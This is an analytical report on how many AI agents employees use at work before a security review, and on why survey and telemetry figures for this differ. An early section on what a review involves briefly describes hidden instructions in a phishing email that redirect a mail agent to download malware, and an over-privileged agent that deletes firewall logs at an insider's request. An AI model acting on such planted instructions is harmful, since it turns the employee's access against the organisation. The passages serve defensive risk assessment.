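# How fast AI agents reach workplaces before security review: the evidence and what it implies

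## What counts as an unreviewed agent, and how the gap is measured

An AI agent is software in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions that tools then carry out on files, accounts or systems. A coding agent, for example, reads a program, edits it, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again. Other agents sort mail, fill in web forms or update customer records. Employers usually want a security review of such software before staff use it for work. In this review, the organisation examines how the tool handles data, what access rights it gets and how to monitor it, then allows, restricts or refuses it.

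An unreviewed agent is one that works on company files before anyone in charge of security has looked at it, whether the employer has banned it, has never heard of it, or knows about it and lets it run. Installing an agent can take minutes and a security review takes days or weeks, so employees often do not wait. How many unreviewed agents there are, and how long each one runs before somebody assesses it, are open questions. The data are difficult to work with, and published answers differ partly because they use different definitions of what to count.

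*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) starts with a practice older than generative AI, shadow IT, in which employees use hardware, software or services without the IT department's approval. They do this because central IT is slow and signing up for a web service is easy, and seldom out of malice. The paper cites a review, covering 107 studies, that concluded that chief information officers vastly underestimate how much shadow IT there is. Generative AI then led to shadow AI, which is any AI tool, whether a chatbot or an agent, that staff use for work outside the approval process. At first, this mostly meant pasting text into a chatbot. Samsung banned generative AI tools for its staff in 2023 after finding that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to one.

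Chatbots and agents both send company text out, but an agent also gets commands back and runs them on a machine that may hold passwords and source code. An unreviewed agent is a kind of shadow AI, but much shadow AI is only chat, so a figure for shadow AI doesn't measure unreviewed agents. Stein (2026) points out in *How are AI agents used?* that user surveys often fail to separate agents from chatbots.

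### What separates an agent from a chatbot

Canale and Soulis classify software as an agent if it meets three conditions. It reaches a language model, either over the internet or on the same computer; it runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions; and it has tools that act on its surroundings, such as a command shell, the file system, a browser or a network service. A plain chatbot meets only the first condition. The test is based on behaviour, so a commercial coding assistant passes, and so can a quickly written script of a few dozen lines.

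The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, sets a higher bar, describing agentic systems as ones that pursue underspecified objectives, act autonomously and create long-term plans. A script that reads an error log, uses a model to diagnose the problem and restarts a server would pass the three-part test but arguably not fit this description. The three-part test is better for counting because an observer can check whether a program calls a model and runs commands, but can't check from outside whether it makes long-term plans.

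Even so, a product's name doesn't show whether it is an agent. Stein notes that ChatGPT can open a user's Google Drive only if the user enables a tool that gives it access. Enabling that tool turns a chatbot into something close to an agent, but a list of installed software looks the same before and after. Stein sorts tools into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something outside the agent. An agent with only perception tools cannot delete a database, though it may read more than it should.

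Agents use many of these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presents as an open standard for connecting AI systems to data sources and tools. A developer writes an MCP server, a small program that offers one or more tools, and any agent that supports the standard can use them. The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) calls MCP the de facto standard for such connections.

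Agents differ from earlier office software in their privileges. An agent that an employee starts under their own login can usually do whatever that login can do. According to the official Model Context Protocol documentation, a server on the user's own machine "runs with your user account permissions". In the documentation's example, the application asks the user to approve each file operation. This helps, but some agents let the user turn such prompts off, and an employee who clicks "allow" has not carried out a security review.

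Text that an agent reads can redirect it, so its reviewer has to ask what is the worst that could be done through the employee's account, whereas a chatbot's reviewer can concentrate on what staff type into it and what the vendor keeps. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a phishing email whose hidden instructions lead a mail-monitoring agent to download malware. In another of its scenarios, a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agent had more access than patching required. A vendor questionnaire would not have caught this, because only the organisation itself can check an agent's permissions against its job.

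### What a review consists of

Universities publish their procedures, which offer a look at ordinary practice. The questions in Marquette University's *AI Tool Assessment* include whether the intended use requires non-public university data and whether the vendor retains prompts. Staff are not to use the tool until it appears on the university's list. Brown University's *Data Security Review Process* (2026) covers trial projects as well as purchases and requires a security questionnaire, which helps classify the data risk. At the University of California, privacy and legal assessments follow the security assessment, according to UC Tech News' *AI Vetting*. The University of Minnesota's *Artificial Intelligence* guidance adds scrutiny of the outside tools and system commands that the AI can call, which is the step that matters most for agents.

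A thorough review of an agent goes further. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors want each agent to have only the permissions its task needs and its own identity, so that the logs distinguish its actions from the employee's. They also want a list of approved third-party components, human-readable records of tool use, human approval for high-stakes actions, and a phased rollout that expands access only as experience accumulates.

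Much of that work is continuous, so a review can go out of date, which makes unreviewed agents harder to count. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company checks a procurement agent's permissions only when it first deploys it. Other agents come to trust its output, and an attacker who breaks into a minor tool in its workflow can then alter contracts and approve payments. The NSA warns that an approved MCP server can often change what it does or what data it touches without approval, and so reach sensitive resources "without triggering any review". Some organisations have a rule for such changes. Under the University of Montana's *Vendor IT Risk Assessment*, a vendor that adds features such as AI to a service already in use should expect a full review. Without such a rule, an agent reviewed in March can be effectively unreviewed by June, even if nobody has installed anything.

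### How agents get in

Canale and Soulis sort agents on office computers into nine classes by how each is packaged, which program hosts it and how it reaches a model. Their scheme leaves out agents that run entirely in a provider's cloud. Seven routes account for most of the ways an agent can bypass approval.

| Route | Example | Why approval can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Installed coding or desktop agent | Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Desktop | The employee downloads it directly |
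| Agentic browser | Perplexity's Comet | It resembles an ordinary browser, but can act on sites where the employee is logged in |
| Personal account | A private AI subscription used on work files | The employee holds the contract and controls the settings |
| Low-code agent builder | A web service for assembling an agent from menus and connecting it to mail or a database | A business team can build the agent without developers |
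| MCP server | A small program that lets an agent edit files | The employee adds it to an agent that may already have approval |
| Home-made script | A short Python program that calls a model in a loop and runs commands | It needs no purchase and has no installer or product name |
| Feature that a vendor switches on | A new agent function in an approved office suite | The organisation reviewed the product before the function existed |

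The routes overlap, so adding up separate counts for each would count some agents two or three times. For example, Claude Code may run inside a code editor, start several MCP servers and reach its model through a reseller, all under a personal account. Many counting methods look for named products, so they undercount home-made scripts.

### Banned, unknown, tolerated, or approved for something else

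An unreviewed agent can relate to an organisation's rules in several ways. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) draws these distinctions from interviews with leaders at 27 Australian operators of critical infrastructure. The interviews were almost entirely about chatbots, but the distinctions also apply to agents.

If an organisation has assessed a tool and refused it, the tool is not, strictly, unreviewed. People who carry on using it are breaking a decision that the organisation has not enforced. But a ban does not imply that anyone assessed the tool. Every organisation in the interviews had blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek on government advice. In practice, a survey question about "unapproved tools" covers both tools that were reviewed and refused and tools that were never reviewed.

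Other unreviewed agents are unknown to the organisation. One interviewee told Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues that staff were building their own document-search systems, and that the organisation learned of them only when the builders wanted to share them. It might never learn of a system that its builder didn't want to share.

Tolerated tools are different because the organisation knows about them. "We'll probably block it after we've given them a corporate-sanctioned version," said another interviewee. This approach is reasonable for a few months, but any measurement that treats every tool known to security as reviewed will miscount these tools.

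The hardest group to classify is approved tools that staff use in ways nobody has assessed. One interviewee described employees combining approved technology with data they were entitled to see, in ways that "hadn't been assessed or approved". Vendors add to this group when they turn on AI features in products already in use. All of these tools would appear as approved in an inventory. Whether they count as unreviewed depends on whether a review covers a product or a particular use of it. For agents, it has to cover the use, because the risk depends heavily on which accounts and tools the agent is connected to.

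### A stock and a duration

The adoption gap is the number or share of agents in use for work at a given time that the organisation has not reviewed. The review lag is the time from an agent's first use for work to the end of its security review.

The review lag starts when an employee first uses an agent, so it is longer than the review itself. Rutgers' *Information Security Risk Management* guidance gives a standard turnaround of 7 to 20 business days for a third-party assessment, but that period can't start until the security office knows about the tool. If an employee uses an agent for three months before mentioning it and the assessment then takes a month, the review lag is four months, even though the security office met its target.

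A simple rule connects the stock to the duration. In a steady state,

unreviewed agents in use = arrivals per month × average months to review.

If 20 new agents come into use each month and each takes four months on average to get through review, then 20 × 4 = 80 unreviewed agents are in use at any time. Halving either the time to get through review or the number of new agents per month would halve that total.

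This is Little's law, a theorem about queues, usually written L = λW, where L is the average number of items in a system, λ is the average arrival rate and W is the average time an item spends there. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) gives a three-line proof. If the number of items in the system is plotted against time over a period of length T, the area under the curve, A, is the total time that all the items spent in the system. The average number in the system is therefore A/T. If N items arrived, the arrival rate is N/T and the average time each spent in the system is A/N, and multiplying these two gives A/T. The result does not depend on the order in which reviewers take the agents or on agents arriving at a steady rate.

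In an office, agents also leave the stock when people stop using them. If half of the 20 monthly arrivals are abandoned after one month and the other half wait four months for review, the stock is 10 × 1 + 10 × 4 = 50, rather than the 80 it would be if all 20 waited four months. Reviewed agents return to the stock when an update changes what they can do, so arrivals must include those returns.

Now suppose that 30 agents arrive each month and the security team can review 10. The backlog grows by 20 a month and reaches 240 after a year. If the team reviews agents in order of arrival, one that arrives at the end of that year waits two years. The backlog never settles, so there is no single "average lag" to put into the formula. Little shows that the equation still holds exactly over any finite period, but the lag then includes only the waiting within that period. Over the first year, the average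 backlog is 120, which equals 30 arrivals a month × an average wait of four months. That average leaves out the remaining wait for the two-thirds of agents still in the queue when the year ends.

Abandonment would limit the backlog. If staff also stop using 5% of the unreviewed agents each month, the backlog levels off at 400, where 10 reviews and 20 abandonments a month offset the 30 arrivals. Even then, staff abandon two out of three agents before anyone reviews them.

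Canale and Soulis model a related quantity, the number of unapproved tools in an organisation, and assume that a fixed share of them disappears every month through discovery or neglect. On that assumption, ordinary shadow IT always levels off. If 20 tools arrive each month and a quarter of the total disappears, the number settles at 80. They then add a term for agents that build further tools, some of which are agents themselves. If these multiply faster than they disappear, the total grows exponentially, however few people work there. Canale and Soulis say that their parameter values are illustrative and that they know of no measurement of how fast agent-made tools create more tools without human involvement.

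The key assumption in all of these models is how removals respond to the size of the backlog. Abandonment rises as the backlog grows, but reviews increase only if the organisation hires more reviewers, automates the work or lowers its standard.

### Employees, computers, organisations, agents, actions

Agent use can be measured in several valid ways that give different numbers. For example, a developer might use Claude Code on a laptop and a desktop, and the AI code editor Cursor on the laptop only. Counting employees or organisations gives one, while counting computers or products gives two. Microsoft's Defender security software, as Canale and Soulis describe it, counts each combination of user, device and agent type, which gives three. Counting the agents' actions may give hundreds in a day.

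Stein gathered download figures for 3,854 MCP servers, which together offered 42,498 tools, about eleven each. Download counts also do not show whether an agent ever called a tool, as Stein acknowledges, so a server that a thousand people downloaded may have less effect than one that a single finance department runs every night.

The widest gulf is between employees and organisations. Imagine organisations of 1,000 people in which each employee independently has a 0.14% chance of using a particular agent. The average organisation then has 1.4 users. The chance that it has at least one is

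1 − (1 − 0.0014)^1000 ≈ 0.75.

"Three-quarters of organisations have this agent on their systems" and "about one employee in 700 uses it" can both be true, because an organisation needs only one user to be counted, and larger organisations are more likely to have one. At that rate of use, about 13% of organisations with 100 employees would have a user, as would practically all of those with 10,000. A vendor whose customers are large companies will therefore report, correctly, that nearly all of them have the problem.

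Independence is unlikely to hold, because colleagues copy each other. If the same number of users came in teams of five, only about 24% of the 1,000-person organisations would have at least one user. The share of organisations with a user is therefore a poor guide to the share of employees who use the agent. If three-quarters of 1,000-person organisations have at least one user, the share of employees using the agent could be anywhere from 0.075%, if each of those organisations has a single user, to 75%, if everyone in them uses it.

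One user with administrator rights may be enough to concern a security team, in which case it makes sense to count organisations. Estimating how much work agents do requires counting users or, preferably, actions.

### Why lags measured on discovered tools mislead

Averaging the time from first use to review across the agents an organisation has already found and reviewed underestimates the review lag, because agents with long lags are more likely to be missing from the records. Epidemiologists call this bias right truncation. Early in an epidemic, people with long incubation periods have not fallen ill yet, so the records hold mostly short ones. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of COVID-19 in early 2020, when the estimated mean incubation period was 3.49 days before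 correction and 4.69 days after it. When an epidemic grows fast and the delays are long, the error can reach 50%.

The backlog with 30 arrivals and 10 reviews a month has both fast growth and long delays. After a year, the team has finished 120 reviews, with an average lag of four months. If it continues at the same pace and in the same order, the average lag for all 360 agents that arrived that year will be twelve months. The team's four-month figure is a third of that, even though its records are accurate. Multiplying 30 arrivals a month by four months gives a backlog of 120, half of the 240 agents actually waiting.

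A snapshot errs the other way and overstates the lag, because agents with slow reviews stay in the queue longer. Suppose half of all agents are reviewed after one month and half after seven, for an average of four months. On any given day, seven of every eight agents still waiting will be slow ones, and the average full lag of the agents in the snapshot will be 6.25 months. Two analysts in the same company, one using closed review tickets and the other a scan of what is running today, could therefore report very different lags without either making an arithmetic mistake.

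Undiscovered agents are harder to deal with because an agent that nobody finds never enters the data. The comparison with disease fails here, since most infections that cause symptoms do so eventually, and an analyst can wait for the data to fill in. The agents that are found tend to be named products or tools whose owners came forward, like the home-built systems that were discovered when staff wanted to share them.

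Charniga and colleagues recommend starting from the earlier event and following cases forward. For agents, that means taking all those first used in January, for example, and recording what share had completed review after three, six and twelve months, counting those that hadn't in the denominator. This requires a date of first use, which is often missing. When a scan finds an agent already installed, the scan date is only the latest possible date of first use. The method also misses undiscovered agents. None of them has been reviewed, so the share reviewed among discovered agents is an upper limit on the share among all agents.

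## What employees and security staff report in surveys

Most published figures on unapproved AI at work come from surveys, because asking people is cheap and needs no access to their computers. Depending on the survey, between a tenth and two-thirds of workers use AI tools that their employer has banned or never approved. Security staff report finding agents they had not known about, yet most also report good visibility. Hardly any of the surveys asked employees about agents in particular, and Microsoft's widely repeated figure on that subject, 29%, did not come from employees.

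### The employee surveys

In March 2026 the research firm Apprize360 surveyed workers and executives for *AI Agents at Work 2026*, a report from Okta, which sells software that controls who can log in to what. *The Access-Trust Gap* (2025) comes from 1Password, which makes password and access software. Williams (2026), in *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed*, covers a survey from BlackFog, which sells protection against data theft. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* reports on a survey by the computer maker Lenovo. The consultancy Deloitte surveyed 25,000 UK workers, and Claims Journal ran Bloomberg's article on the results as *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026). Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 global study of 48,000 people.

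| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okta | 492 knowledge workers in seven countries, all recent AI users | Ever used an AI tool for work without explicit approval | 52% |
| Okta | The same workers | Does so regularly | 24% |
| BlackFog, via Williams | 2,000 employees of UK and US companies with more than 500 staff | Uses AI tools that the employer has not approved | 49% |
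| Global study, via Canale and Soulis | 48,000 respondents | Has used AI in ways that break the employer's policies | 44% |
| 1Password | 5,200 desk workers in six countries | Has used AI applications that the company did not buy or approve | 27% |
| Lenovo, via Help Net Security | 6,000 full-time employees of large organisations | Uses AI outside the IT department's influence and governance | A fifth to a third |
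| Deloitte, via Claims Journal | 25,000 UK workers | Uses unsanctioned AI tools | Nearly a quarter |
| Deloitte, via Claims Journal | The same workers | Has used a tool that the employer has banned or would disapprove of | Almost a tenth |

The figures differ mainly because the surveys used different questions and different groups of respondents. Random error accounts for little of the spread. With simple random sampling, a survey of 492 people would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, and one of 25,000 people would have a margin well under 1 point.

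Okta asked whether workers had *ever* used an AI tool without explicit approval from IT or security, so its 52% includes anyone who tried a chatbot once in 2023. For a fixed group of people, this share can't fall, even if their employers review and approve every tool. The 24% who use unapproved tools regularly are a closer measure of the adoption gap. The time frame doesn't fully explain the high figures, though. Half of workers in a survey by the office-equipment maker Ricoh used unapproved tools every month, according to *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026).

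Survey results also depend on whether the question is about "unapproved" or "banned" tools. Deloitte asked the same workers about both. Nearly a quarter use unsanctioned tools, but fewer than a tenth have used one that their employer has banned or would disapprove of. Most of the unsanctioned use therefore seems to involve tools that nobody has ruled on, or that workers believe their employer would accept. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because workers have to guess what their employer would disapprove of.

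Yet *'Intentionally hide using AI'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that two-thirds of office workers in a survey by the software company PagerDuty secretly use banned tools. That is about seven times Deloitte's figure for a slightly broader category, so the two figures are unlikely to both describe a typical workforce. The higher one is hard to reconcile, at least in Britain, with Henley Business School's *New survey finds AI acceptance on the rise but workers remain overwhelmed* (2026). In that survey, 60% of 2,900 full-time workers said that their employer had no AI guidelines or that they were unsure whether it had any, and workers who don't know of a ban can't knowingly break it.

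Questions about breaking policy produce different numbers again, though two surveys agree surprisingly well. Among 1Password's respondents whose companies had an AI policy, 94% said they followed it, including 37% who did so only "most of the time". Together with the remaining 6%, about 43% do not always comply, close to the 44% in the global study who admitted breaking policy. Only 27% of 1Password's full sample had used an unapproved AI application. This figure can be lower because an employee who pastes a customer list into an approved chatbot may break the policy without using an unapproved tool. An employee can also use an unreviewed agent without breaking an AI policy if the employer does not have one.

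The use of personal accounts is a poor substitute for either measure. Canale and Soulis cite a 2024 study by Microsoft and LinkedIn in which 78% of AI users brought their own tools to work, but some employers are happy with this. In a survey of 1,000 people by Deloitte's Irish firm, reported by IFSC.ie, 65% of employees used free tools or paid for their own, while 46% worked for a company that encouraged generative AI. If those percentages have the same base, at least 11% used free or self-funded tools and worked for a company that encouraged generative AI. Network logs can identify personal accounts, but they have the same limitation.

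### Who answered

Everyone in Okta's worker sample had used AI in the previous three months, so the 52% is a share of AI users, not of all workers. In Britain, Okta's figure was 55%, and Deloitte found that 63% of UK workers had used AI at work. Applying Okta's 55% to that 63% gives about 35% of all workers, compared with Deloitte's figure of nearly a quarter. The different denominators therefore explain about two-thirds of the gap between the two surveys, and the word "ever" probably explains some of the rest. A sensible working estimate would be that between a quarter and a third of UK workers use some unapproved AI, counting tools of every kind.

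1Password surveyed 1,901 IT and security professionals and 3,299 other knowledge workers, so more than a third of its respondents work in IT or security, a far larger share than in an ordinary office. Among the IT and security professionals, 1% did not know their company's AI policy, compared with 11% of the other workers, and 6% believed there was no policy, compared with 16%. BlackFog surveyed only companies with more than 500 employees, which leaves out small firms where the owner may also handle IT.

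Country comparisons are even less reliable. Okta found that 67% of workers in the United States use unapproved AI, against 32% in Germany and 31% in France. On 1Password's own page about its survey, the United States comes last of five countries at 25%, behind France and Germany at 27% each. The two surveys differ by only 4 points for France and 5 for Germany, but by 42 for the United States, which is far too much to be chance.

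Okta nevertheless suggests that French and German executives have better grounds for their confidence, because fewer of their workers use unapproved tools. About a tenth of its respondents came from each of the two countries. If the worker sample had the same mix, it included around 50 workers in France, and a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 13 points. The headline figure of 52% also depends on the mix, since weighting each country's figure by its share of respondents gives the same number. A sample with equal numbers from the United States, France and Germany would have given about 43%.

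### Very few questions about agents

In Okta's survey, 68% of workers said they used AI agents, more than the 62% who said they used language models or chatbots. This would be surprising if respondents had applied anything like the test from Canale and Soulis, which requires a loop and tools that act. But when Okta asked workers about sharing data, it gave Microsoft Copilot, Zendesk AI and Salesforce Einstein as examples of agents. Copilot can be an agent or a writing aid, depending on which functions the employee uses, so someone who had only asked it to shorten an email could reasonably have reported using an agent.

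Okta also did not publish a figure for workers using unapproved agents. Its two percentages, 52% and 68%, are compatible with any share of AI users from zero to 52%. Multiplying them gives 35%, but that calculation assumes that using agents and using unapproved tools are independent, and that everyone who does both used an agent as the unapproved tool. No evidence supports either assumption. A developer might, for example, use an approved coding agent and an unapproved chatbot.

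According to Williams, 51% of BlackFog's respondents had connected or integrated AI tools with other work systems or apps without the IT department's approval or oversight. This is a better question for studying agents, because they often rely on such connections. The figure is also slightly higher than the 49% who use unapproved tools. If both percentages refer to all respondents, at least 2% of them use no unapproved tool but have still made an unapproved connection, presumably by connecting a tool their employer had allowed without getting that use reviewed. The real number could be much larger.

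Still, 51% is an upper limit for unreviewed agents in that sample only if every agent needs such a connection. A coding agent that works on files in a folder may not need one, or its user may not think of that file access as a connection. Many connections also have little to do with agents. For example, a plug-in that puts meeting summaries into a notes app would count, even though it may follow the same fixed steps every time.

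Other surveys address the subject indirectly. Deloitte's *2026 Human Capital Trends* found that 44% of UK workers had used AI to automate part of their job, often without their employer's knowledge, compared with 41% globally. "Automate" might mean running an agent every night or having a chatbot write a paragraph every Friday, so the figure does not measure agent use alone. In Okta's survey, 16% of workers had given an AI tool login credentials or passwords in the previous six months, rising to more than 20% among those who used unapproved tools. Sharing a password with any AI tool exposes it, and an agent could also use it to act in the worker's accounts.

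None of these surveys measures the review lag, because none asked when people started using a tool or when its review ended. The closest evidence is in Okta's survey, which lists workers' reasons for using unapproved tools. Of those workers, 57% said the approval process was too slow or difficult, 80% said it was easier to use their own accounts, and 78% said their team already used the tool and considered it normal. Only 6% said they were unaware that they needed approval. Faster reviews might help, but a team that has used a tool for months has little reason to submit it.

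### Hidden use and mistaken answers

People who hide their AI use from a manager may also hide it from a pollster, which would make all these figures too low. Concealment is common. In the global study that Canale and Soulis cite, 61% of employees had avoided revealing when they used AI. In the 2024 Microsoft and LinkedIn study, 52% of those who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. HRreview's *UK workers 'hide AI use and fear its social implications'* reports that a third of more than 1,500 British workers did not tell bosses or senior colleagues about their AI use.

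These percentages cannot be used to correct the survey figures, however. Many people hide AI use for reasons unrelated to security. Around one in four in the HRreview poll thought that co-workers would question their ability if they admitted it, and 63% of Deloitte's UK respondents worried that their manager might think AI could do their job. Employees may hide even approved tools for these reasons. Respondents who say they hide AI use from their boss have also disclosed that use in the survey.

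Workers are just as likely to make the opposite mistake and report an approved tool as unapproved. Among Henley's respondents, 60% lacked guidelines or were unsure about them, so many workers can't know whether a tool is approved, and an honest person in doubt may say it isn't. Suppose 40% of a workforce use unapproved tools and a quarter of them deny it, while 15% of everyone else wrongly say yes. The survey result would be 30% + 9% = 39%, close to the true 40%, even though more than a fifth of those who said yes were wrong. Without the mistaken yes answers, the result would be 30%. An analyst who doesn't know both error rates can't tell whether to adjust a published figure up or down.

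Employees may also under-report agents because they don't recognise that they are using them. 1Password found that 52% of its respondents had downloaded work apps without approval, and calls this figure "almost certainly an undercount" because people don't think of tools that run in a browser as apps. An agent inside an approved browser, or a new function in the office suite, is even harder to notice. Promising anonymity does not correct this bias, because these employees are not concealing anything.

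Employees can say whether a tool was approved, but rarely whether it was reviewed. A worker whose manager said "fine, go ahead" will describe the tool as approved, even if no one from security has seen it. In BlackFog's survey, 21% believed that their employer would overlook the use of unapproved tools as long as the work arrived on time. In a survey by the British company Red Eagle Tech, 32% of respondents had used consumer AI tools for work without their employer's knowledge, and the figure changed little even under outright bans, according to The European's *Unclear AI rules risk driving talent away from UK employers, survey suggests*.

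### Executives and security staff

Of the 292 executives in Okta's survey, 90% were confident in their organisation's visibility into AI tools, and 95% were confident that employees used AI responsibly. Okta compares this with the 52% of workers who said they had used unapproved tools, and concludes that leaders have a blind spot. That may well be true, but the comparison doesn't prove it. Apprize360 recruited the executives and workers separately, so they may not work at the same companies. A company can also know about a tool without having approved it, as with the tolerated tools in the Australian interviews.

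The executives also had some reason to be generous. In Okta's sample, 91% led or oversaw teams responsible for AI implementation, governance, security or strategy, so many were assessing their own work. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026*, only 47% of chief information security officers were confident that they could identify *all* the AI agents in their environment. That is a narrower claim than having "visibility into AI tools", and a careful person could agree with the broader claim but not the narrower one.

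The most direct evidence on unknown agents is Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an online survey of 418 IT and security professionals conducted in January 2026. Token Security, which sells software for finding and controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. Analysts at the Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, handled the data. In the previous year, 82% of respondents had discovered agents they had not known about, and 41% had done so more than once, yet 68% reported high confidence in their visibility of agents. In the same survey, 65% reported at least one incident involving an agent, compared with 47% in a separate Alliance survey for the security company Zenity.

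Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) reports that 82% of enterprises discovered at least one unknown "AI agent or workflow" within a one-year period. The press release is headlined "82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments", but an agent is no longer unknown once security staff discover it, and they may have reviewed or removed it soon afterwards. The 82% also counts discoveries of workflows that are not agents, such as a fixed sequence of steps that calls a model once to summarise a form.

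What the 82% measures, then, is a combination of how many agents are present and how hard people look. If an organisation has k unknown agents and finds each one within a year with probability d, independently of the others, its chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − d)^k.

An organisation with 10 unknown agents and a 16% chance of finding each has about an 82% chance of finding at least one, and so does an organisation with 34 unknown agents and a 5% chance of finding each. Both are equally likely to report a discovery in the survey, though the second has more than three times as many agents. An organisation that never looks will usually report no discoveries. If the survey figure rises next year, the cause could be more agents or better scanners, and companies such as Token are selling more scanners.

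The Alliance reports that 68% of respondents claimed high visibility and 82% had found an unknown agent, and it presents this as a mismatch between perception and reality. The two figures add up to 150%, so at least half of all respondents must be in both groups. But finding unknown agents is part of having good visibility, so this overlap doesn't by itself show that their confidence was misplaced. Comparing discovery rates between confident respondents and the rest would help, but the published totals allow a rate anywhere from 74% to 100% among the confident and from 44% to 100% among the rest. The confident respondents may have found more agents because they searched harder, or fewer because they didn't search.

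In the same article, the Alliance distinguishes having a reasonable sense of what is running, which is enough for daily operations, from being sure that every agent is on the list. The second standard is the one that matters for review, and respondents seem to know that they fall short of it. In another Alliance survey, for the identity company Strata, 84% of organisations doubted that they could pass a compliance audit focused on agents' behaviour or access. David Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre made a similar point about shadow AI in the Bloomberg article that Claims Journal republished: "IT security teams should not assume they are seeing the full picture."

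Respondents to Token's survey most often named internal automation and scripting environments (51%) as places where they found unknown agents, a result that is hard to dismiss as marketing. Platforms for language models, including custom assistants and plug-ins, followed at 47%. Online software with built-in automation was named by 40%, as were workflows created by developers. Like searches for named products, employee surveys that ask about "tools" probably miss many of these agents, since few people would describe a script they wrote themselves as an unapproved tool.

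### The 14.4% that went live with full approval

The survey figure that most closely matches the definition of an unreviewed agent comes from Gravitee, which sells a platform for managing the interfaces through which programs exchange data. According to a summary by the website Shadow AI Watch, only 14.4% of agents went live with full security and IT approval. If that were a sound estimate for companies in general, more than five in six agents would start work without full approval, and much of the uncertainty in this section would disappear.

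Two accounts of the report differ on what the figure measures. Shadow AI Watch treats it as a share of *agents*. In *1.5 Million Enterprise AI Agents At Risk of 'Going Rogue'*, Quinn treats it as a share of development *teams*, "barely 14%" of which have full security approval for their new agents. Neither quotes the survey question. They also differ on the sample. Quinn mentions 750 chief technology officers and technology vice-presidents in Britain and the United States, whom the research firm Opinion Matters polled in December 2025. Shadow AI Watch describes that group and a separate one of 919 managers and technical staff, and attributes the findings about actual practice to the larger group.

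The share of organisations with full approval for all their agents can be very different from the share of agents with full approval. Shadow AI Watch gives an average of 37 agents per organisation. Suppose that every organisation had exactly 37, and that 14.4% of organisations had full approval for all of them. If the other 85.6% each had one agent without full approval, almost 98% of all agents would be fully approved. If they had no fully approved agents, the share would be only 14.4%. The published percentage is consistent with both cases.

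Sources also disagree about another number from the same report. Shadow AI Watch writes that 47% of deployed agents are *not* actively monitored or secured. Quinn writes that organisations monitor or secure an average of 47% of their agents, leaving more than half without oversight. Gravitee's widely reported estimate that 1.5 million of the 3 million agents in the two countries are at risk fits both versions, because 47% and 53% of 3 million are both about 1.5 million.

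Even if the figure is read as a share of agents, "without full approval" is broader than "unreviewed". The remaining 85.6% include agents with no approval, agents with partial approval, and agents approved by teams other than security. An agent that security had assessed but IT had not yet signed off would be among them. The figure is most safely read as a sign that full approval before launch was unusual among the people Gravitee surveyed, and it should not be used to calculate how many agents have gone unreviewed. One practitioner's remark in the report, quoted by Shadow AI Watch, may be more informative: "we have all been using our own personal accounts with the agents".

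### Microsoft's Cyber Pulse

Microsoft's *Cyber Pulse*, published in February 2026, states that 29% of employees have already turned to unsanctioned AI agents for work tasks. This looks like the figure missing from the evidence so far, since it concerns employees' use of agents without approval. It also comes from a company with customers almost everywhere.

The 29% comes from a survey of data security professionals rather than employees. The sentence that gives the figure attributes it to more than 1,700 of these professionals, whom the research agency Hypothesis Group surveyed for Microsoft, and the footnote cites Microsoft's Data Security Index. The blog post that launched the report, Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents*, also has a footnote that attributes the 29% to this group. According to the methodology of the index, Microsoft's *Unifying Data Protection and AI Innovation*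 (2026), 1,725 data security leaders in ten countries completed a 25-minute online questionnaire between 16 July and 11 August 2025. All were senior decision-makers at organisations with at least 500 employees, and Hypothesis Group excluded education, government and non-profit organisations.

The 29% does not appear in the text of the index, but two similar figures there suggest how it was produced. According to the index, the "% of employees" using personal credentials to access generative AI for work rose from 53% to 58% in a year, and the share using personal devices rose from 48% to 57%. Both charts have the note "Among surveyed data security decision-makers", so these leaders either estimated what proportion of their staff did these things or said whether their staff did them at all. If the 29% was produced the same way, it is either an average of managers' guesses or the share of managers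 who know or suspect that unsanctioned agents are in use somewhere in the company. If it is the share of managers, readers can infer almost nothing from it about how many employees use such agents.

Managers' guesses have some value, but they are least reliable on hidden use. Managers may underestimate it as badly as chief information officers underestimate shadow IT, which would make the 29% figure too low. Worry about agents might instead lead them to overestimate it. In the same index, 38% of decision-makers said they were concerned about employees using agents without proper approval or human oversight. The answers also date from the summer of 2025, so a forecast for the end of 2026 cannot treat them as current.

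The figure was stated more firmly as it was repeated. One Microsoft news page says that 29% of employees "report using" unsanctioned agents, although the answers came from security leaders. Another Microsoft page has the headline "Nearly one in three employees use unapproved AI agents at work", but its method note names only the 1,725 security leaders and the company's telemetry. An accurate citation would say that Microsoft derived the 29% from security leaders' answers in mid-2025. Listing it in a table beside Okta's or BlackFog's results as though employees had supplied it would be misleading.

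The report's other well-known figure, that more than 80% of Fortune 500 companies use active agents, is better supported but has a narrower meaning. Microsoft took it from its own telemetry, the records that its software makes automatically. The figure covers only agents built with two of Microsoft's low-code products, Copilot Studio and Agent Builder. An agent counted as "active" if it was in production and had at least one exchange with a user, or at least one autonomous run, during the last 28 days of November 2025.

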